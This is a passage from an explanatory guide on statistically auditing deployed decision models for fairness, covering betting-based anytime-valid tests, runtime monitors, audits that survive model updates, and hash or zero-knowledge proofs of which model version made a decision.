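Checking more often raises the risk of a false positive. Some auditors add each new case to the earlier ones, recalculate the p-value and stop once it drops below 0.05. Anyone who keeps doing this is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually, as Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*.

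An auditor who plans exactly 12 tests can use a threshold of 0.42% for each, which keeps the total risk of a false alarm below 5%. If the testing has no planned end, the auditor could start with a threshold of 2.5% and halve it after each test. By the twelfth test the threshold would be only about 0.001%, so a gap that opened after a year would have to be very large for the auditor to detect it.

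### Testing by betting

*Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that an auditor can check after every case. An imaginary sceptic bets that the model treats two groups differently, and the auditor tracks how much money she has.

Suppose the emergency department wants to compare the model's true positive rates for patients who speak the local language and patients who don't. Each round takes one patient who needed urgent care from each group. The sceptic starts with a stake of 1. In each round, she bets 40% of what she has that the model correctly flagged the patient who speaks the language and missed the one who doesn't.

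| Pair | Speaker | Other patient | Stake multiplied by | New stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caught | Missed | 1.4 | 1.40 |
| 2 | Caught | Caught | 1 | 1.40 |
| 3 | Missed | Caught | 0.6 | 0.84 |
| 4 | Caught | Missed | 1.4 | 1.18 |
| 5 | Caught | Missed | 1.4 | 1.65 |

In general,

new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(a − b)]

where a and b are 1 if the model caught the patient and 0 if it didn't, and λ is the share she bets. A negative λ is a bet in the other direction. She has to choose λ before she sees the pair, since otherwise she could always win. The method of Chugg and colleagues starts with λ at zero, adjusts it after each result and never bets more than half the stake.

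The auditor raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20. If 1,000 sceptics each start with €1 and test a fair model, they will have €1,000 between them on average, however they bet, because wins and losses are equally likely. If each stops on reaching €20, no more than 50 can get there on average, because 51 would hold €1,020. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5% over the whole life of the audit, however often the auditor checks.

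A smaller gap takes much longer to trigger an alarm. With true positive rates of 88% and 50%, the 40% bet would typically reach 20 after about 26 pairs. With rates of 80% and 75%, even the best fixed bet would need about 840 pairs. A hospital with 100 urgent patients a year in the smaller group would need more than eight years to collect that many.

The auditor therefore can't treat a year without an alarm as a pass. The test can also be too sensitive, because it checks for any difference at all and, with enough data, will raise an alarm over a permanent gap of 0.1 points. To tolerate a gap of up to 3 points, the sceptic splits her money equally between two bets, one that the first group does better by more than 3 points and one that the second does. The test raises an alarm when either half has grown 40-fold.

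If an audit has to stop early, Chugg and colleagues allow one random draw to decide the verdict. With a final stake of 5, the auditor would report bias with 25% probability. This keeps the false alarm rate at 5%, but a hospital could reasonably object to a verdict that depends on the draw.

### What the bet assumes about sampling

The basic test needs people drawn at random from each group. An auditor can also weight data collected for another purpose, if each person's chance of entering the sample is known. The auditor then has to make smaller bets to keep the stake from going negative, so the test takes longer to raise an alarm.

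Weighting can't make up for missing outcomes, such as those of a lender's refused applicants. But the lender can run the test on approval rates, which are available the same day.

### When the model changes midway

An auditor can carry the same stake through an update. The guarantee then covers the claim that no version had a gap at any time. If that claim is true, the chance of a false alarm is still at most 5%. If a lasting gap opens after an update, the stake will eventually reach 20.

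Chugg and colleagues tested this on US census data by replacing a fair model with an unfair one after 400 rounds. The betting test stayed within its set false alarm rate, while ordinary tests with a shrinking allowance sometimes exceeded 10%, the highest rate the researchers set. But they report a gap of about 1.1 after the switch, and a difference between two rates can't exceed 1, so the experiment supports the claim about false alarms better than any claim about speed. The gaps in their other datasets were about 3 and 6 percentage points.

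Carrying the stake over has two drawbacks. First, a sceptic who bets against a fair model for a long time tends to lose money. With a fixed bet of 40% and true positive rates of 80% in both groups, 100 pairs would typically reduce her stake to about 0.06, and she would have to recover that loss before a new gap could raise an alarm. Adjusting the bets reduces the loss. Second, an alarm doesn't identify the version responsible. If a biased January version raised the stake to 15, a few chance wins against a fair February version could trigger the alarm.

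The auditor could start each version with a new stake, but 12 new stakes a year with an alarm threshold of 20 could bring back the 46% risk of a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 240 for each version would limit the yearly risk to 5%. Reaching that threshold would take about 80% more pairs, which a version that lasts only a month may not provide.

Restarting is also a way to look for changes. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (Xu, 2026) applies related tests to models that predict which American homeowners will pay off their mortgages early, using 1.3 million loans. Xu retrained one model every January and left another frozen. The tests concern calibration, not fairness. They check the slope b of the calibration curve, which is how strongly actual early repayment rises with the model's score. Many more people repay early when interest rates fall, so Xu takes the number of early repayments each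 month as given and looks only at which loans were repaid.

From January 2016 to August 2025, a test with a single starting date raised no alarm for either model, so there was not enough evidence that either model's slope had fallen below 0.646, the minimum Xu tolerated. A second test, which started afresh every month and looked for changes in the slope, signalled a fall for the frozen model in April 2018 and, in a supplementary run, a rise for the retrained model in August 2019. These results are compatible because a slope can change without falling below the minimum. The frozen model's slope over the whole period was about 0.76.

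The two tests also limit false alarms differently. A test with a single starting date has at most a 5% chance of ever raising one. A test restarted every month will eventually raise one, but the average wait is at least 20 months. If an audit report mentions only "a 5% level", readers can't tell which guarantee applies.

### Passing a model and searching for weak spots

A test can also have a second boundary, at which the auditor stops and declares the model compliant. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026), an outside auditor queries a fixed model one case at a time, stopping when the evidence for compliance or a violation is strong enough, or when the queries run out. Models whose gap was close to the permitted limit often got no verdict. True positive rates were harder to compare than approval rates because they include only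 people who had the outcome. The researchers treat their boundaries as working rules and don't claim an exact limit on errors, so a pass under this method is weaker evidence than an alarm under the betting test.

Zhou and colleagues let the auditor choose which subgroup to bet against as results come in. Suppose the emergency department requires a true positive rate of at least 75% in every subgroup, and the auditor suspects that one subgroup's rate is only 50%. Each missed patient doubles the stake (0.50/0.25), and each patient caught reduces it by a third (0.50/0.75). If catches and misses alternate, starting with a catch, the stake reaches 17.8 after 20 patients. One more miss raises it to 35.5 and triggers the alarm.

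They report reaching conclusions with as few as 20 cases in some experiments. Finding no weak subgroup shows that the model is sound only if the auditor's search method would have found one if it existed. They also assume that the model stays the same, so an auditor can't combine last month's passing result with this month's evidence if the model was updated in between.

### Monitoring every decision

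Runtime monitoring estimates fairness after each decision instead of waiting for an alarm. *Monitoring of Static Fairness* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) presents monitors that follow a stream of loan or college admission decisions and give an interval for the chosen fairness measure. Each update took less than a millisecond, so computing time is no obstacle.

The intervals come in two kinds. One is right with 95% confidence at any single moment, but over an endless run it will almost certainly be wrong at some point. The other has a 95% chance of being right at every moment. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2025), in *Algorithmic Fairness*, give formulas for both when the rate being measured is constant. For one group's approval rate, the margins are:

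| Decisions in that group | Right at one chosen moment | Right at every moment |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±9.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±3.1 points |

An auditor who checks every day and acts on the worst result needs the wider interval, but the narrower one is enough for a single check on a date fixed beforehand.

Monitors of both kinds depend on assumptions about how the system can change. The 2025 monitors of Henzinger and colleagues assume that the system's underlying probabilities stay the same, an assumption that retraining can easily violate. In an example from Cano and colleagues, a system favours one side 90% of the time for a long time, then favours the other side just as strongly. A monitor that assumes a constant rate would report long-run bias with high confidence, although the two periods balance out. People refused in the first period might still object,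 so the long-run average may be the wrong thing to measure.

Cano and colleagues also show that if there are no limits on how a system's behaviour can change, no monitor can determine whether it will be fair in the long run. A bank could treat two groups equally for a million decisions and then stop approving applicants from one of them. Until then, its record would be identical to that of a bank that never changed. A monitor can still report accurately on past decisions.

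*Runtime Monitoring of Dynamic Fairness Properties* (Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that does allow for retraining. Its monitor tracks the difference between two groups' average credit scores while a bank's lending policy changes in unknown ways. The monitor needs a rule for how each event changes the average. If a repayment raises a person's score by one point and a default lowers it by one, 10 repayments and 30 defaults lower the average of a group of 1,000 by 0.02 points.

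This can reveal harm that a comparison of approval rates would miss. A bank may approve the same share of creditworthy people in each group and still make many loans that members of one group can't repay, which lowers those borrowers' credit scores. But the rule has to be correct, and few auditors could write a correct one for how the next retraining will change a model's error rates.

Software for this work is still developing. In *FairMon*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026) found that available monitoring tools had critical shortcomings for fairness, and built one that lets auditors specify measures such as a group's approval rate more concisely.

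### Keeping the audited answers the same

Testing after each update finds bias when the new version is already in use. Some researchers instead want the original audit to establish which later models would be acceptable.

Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Active Fairness Auditing*, start from the problem that an ordinary audit's estimate can become wrong when the company changes its model. Suppose an auditor checks a model's decisions for a random 10,000 of the 20,000 people in a group and finds that half were approved. The estimate of 50% is accurate for that model. But if the company's models are flexible enough, it can switch to one that gives the same answers for those 10,000 people and different answers for the rest. The group's approval rate could then be anything from 25% to 75%.

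Their remedy is to choose the queries so that every model of the same type that gives the same answers must have nearly the same gap in approval rates. The company may then change its model as long as the audited answers stay the same. A large enough random sample can also achieve this, but the number of queries required grows with the variety of models the company could use. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024) note in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* that auditors usually have a limited number of queries, agreed with the platform beforehand.

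Ordinary retraining can easily violate this condition. If an audit used 1,000 randomly chosen queries and an update flips one decision in 1,000, there is a 63% chance that at least one audited answer changes. The guarantee then lapses, even if the update corrected a mistake.

Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, go further and argue that the queries constrain the model so tightly that it can hardly change. This is a little too strong, because Yan and Zhang's best procedure stops once all the remaining models have nearly the same gap, which may happen while those models still disagree about many individuals. But that procedure takes too much computation to be practical, and it requires the auditor to know what type of model the company uses.

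### Finding the models that keep the audited gap

Ajarra and Basu ask the owner to declare what kind of model it wants to use next, but the auditor doesn't need to know what kind it uses now. The auditor estimates the gap in approval rates from a random sample of the current model's decisions, then looks for models of the declared kind with the same gap. The owner may then switch between those models.

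A set of models is weakly auditable if the auditor can reliably find one such model from a limited sample. It is strongly auditable if the auditor can find all of them without including any model whose gap is too different.

The sample size the auditor needs depends on the statistical parity (SP) dimension, which measures how many different patterns of unequal treatment the declared models can produce. For example, models that separate approvals from refusals with a straight line can approve or refuse three applicants in all eight possible ways. If two applicants are from one group and one is from another, those eight ways produce only five different gaps between the groups' approval rates: −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100 percentage points. The SP dimension is the base-2 logarithm of 5, about 2.3, while the VC dimension, the usual measure of how hard such models are to learn, is 3.

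Ajarra and Basu prove that a set of candidate models is weakly auditable exactly when its SP dimension is finite. This dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, so checking a gap in approval rates needs, roughly, no more information than learning the model. Any finite set is also strongly auditable, but a set with an infinite VC dimension is neither weakly nor strongly auditable. Real models have a finite number of parameters, but the required sample can still be very large. For 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of 5 points and 95% confidence, the formula for weak auditing gives about 86,000 decisions. Halving the tolerance roughly quadruples that number.

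A sample that large is big enough for the estimated gap to be close to the true one for every model in the declared set at once. The owner could retrain repeatedly and check each version on the same sample without the risk of picking one whose gap looks small only by chance. This works only while each version stays in the set and the applicants remain like those in the sample.

The experiments are less convincing than the proofs. Ajarra and Busu started with a logistic regression on COMPAS and student grade data, and considered replacing it with a neural network or a random forest. Since they couldn't examine every possible replacement, they sampled a limited number of them and estimated what share had the same gap as the original. With 1,000 decisions, the estimate was off by at most half a percentage point.

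An accurate share doesn't show that the auditor chose the right models, because ten models wrongly included and ten wrongly left out would cancel out. The paper's text states that the error in the gap stayed below the tolerance of 0.5 points, but its results table gives 2.3 points for COMPAS and 0.8 for the students.

### The same gap from a much worse model

A model that keeps the audited gap may still be unfair, because the original gap may have been too large. If the original model approved one group 20 percentage points more often, a permitted update could favour the other group by 20 points, because Ajarra and Basu measure only the size of the gap, not which group it favours. An auditor should decide whether the original gap is acceptable and record which group it favours.

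Preserving one measure also does little to preserve anything else. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants in each of two groups, and 60 in each would repay. The new model treats group A as before but approves 50 applicants from group B by lottery.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Share of group A approved | 60% | 60% |
| Share of group B approved | 50% | 50% |
| Gap in approval rates | 10 points | 10 points |
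| Group A: approved among those who would repay | 90% | 90% |
| Group B: approved among those who would repay | 75% | 50% |
| Correct decisions, both groups | 84% | 69% |

The gap in approval rates is unchanged overall, but among people who would repay it has grown from 15 to 40 points. About half of group B's applicants get a different decision. An owner who relies on this method therefore also needs to limit each group's error rates and the number of predictions that change between versions, and has to test every new version against those limits.

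### Proving which version made a decision

An auditor also has to know that the model in use is the one somebody examined. The easiest evidence to collect is a version record based on hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, and with a modern function nobody knows a practical way to make two different files that produce the same string. The auditor can record the hashes of the parameters, the decision threshold and the software that prepares the inputs. The lender then logs the same hashes with every decision. If the lender also sends each day's log to the auditor, it can't change the record later without the auditor being able to detect it.

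For an ordinary credit model, computing the hashes takes seconds at most, and keeping a 10-megabyte model from every night of the year takes less than 4 gigabytes.

A matching hash shows that two files are the same, but not that the lender used that file to make its decisions. To check, the auditor can take a random sample of logged decisions, run the archived model on the same inputs and compare the scores. If the lender used another model for 5% of its decisions, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

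A supplier that wants to keep its parameters secret can use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the private data behind it. The supplier first publishes a commitment, which works like a sealed copy of the audited parameters. It can then prove to the auditor that those parameters give a particular score for a particular input. Many proof systems work with whole numbers, so the proof may cover a rounded version of the model, which the auditor should also test.

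Producing a proof usually takes far more computing than making the decision, and the amount rises with the size of the model, so proofs are much easier to produce for a scorecard than for a large language model. If one proof took 10 seconds, a lender with 5,000 decisions a day would need about 14 hours of computing to prove them all, but only 10 minutes to prove a sample of 60. The auditor has to choose the sample after the lender has committed to the day's decisions. Otherwise the lender could use the audited model only for the cases it expects to prove.

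Proving which model was used doesn't show that the model is still suitable. A hospital could have proved every year that it was using the original EuroSCORE, even as the model's predictions became less accurate. The proof also doesn't show that someone entered the patient's details correctly. If a bank retrains its model every night, each new version's hash will differ from the audited one. The auditor can then tell which version made each decision, but still has to test that version on recent cases.
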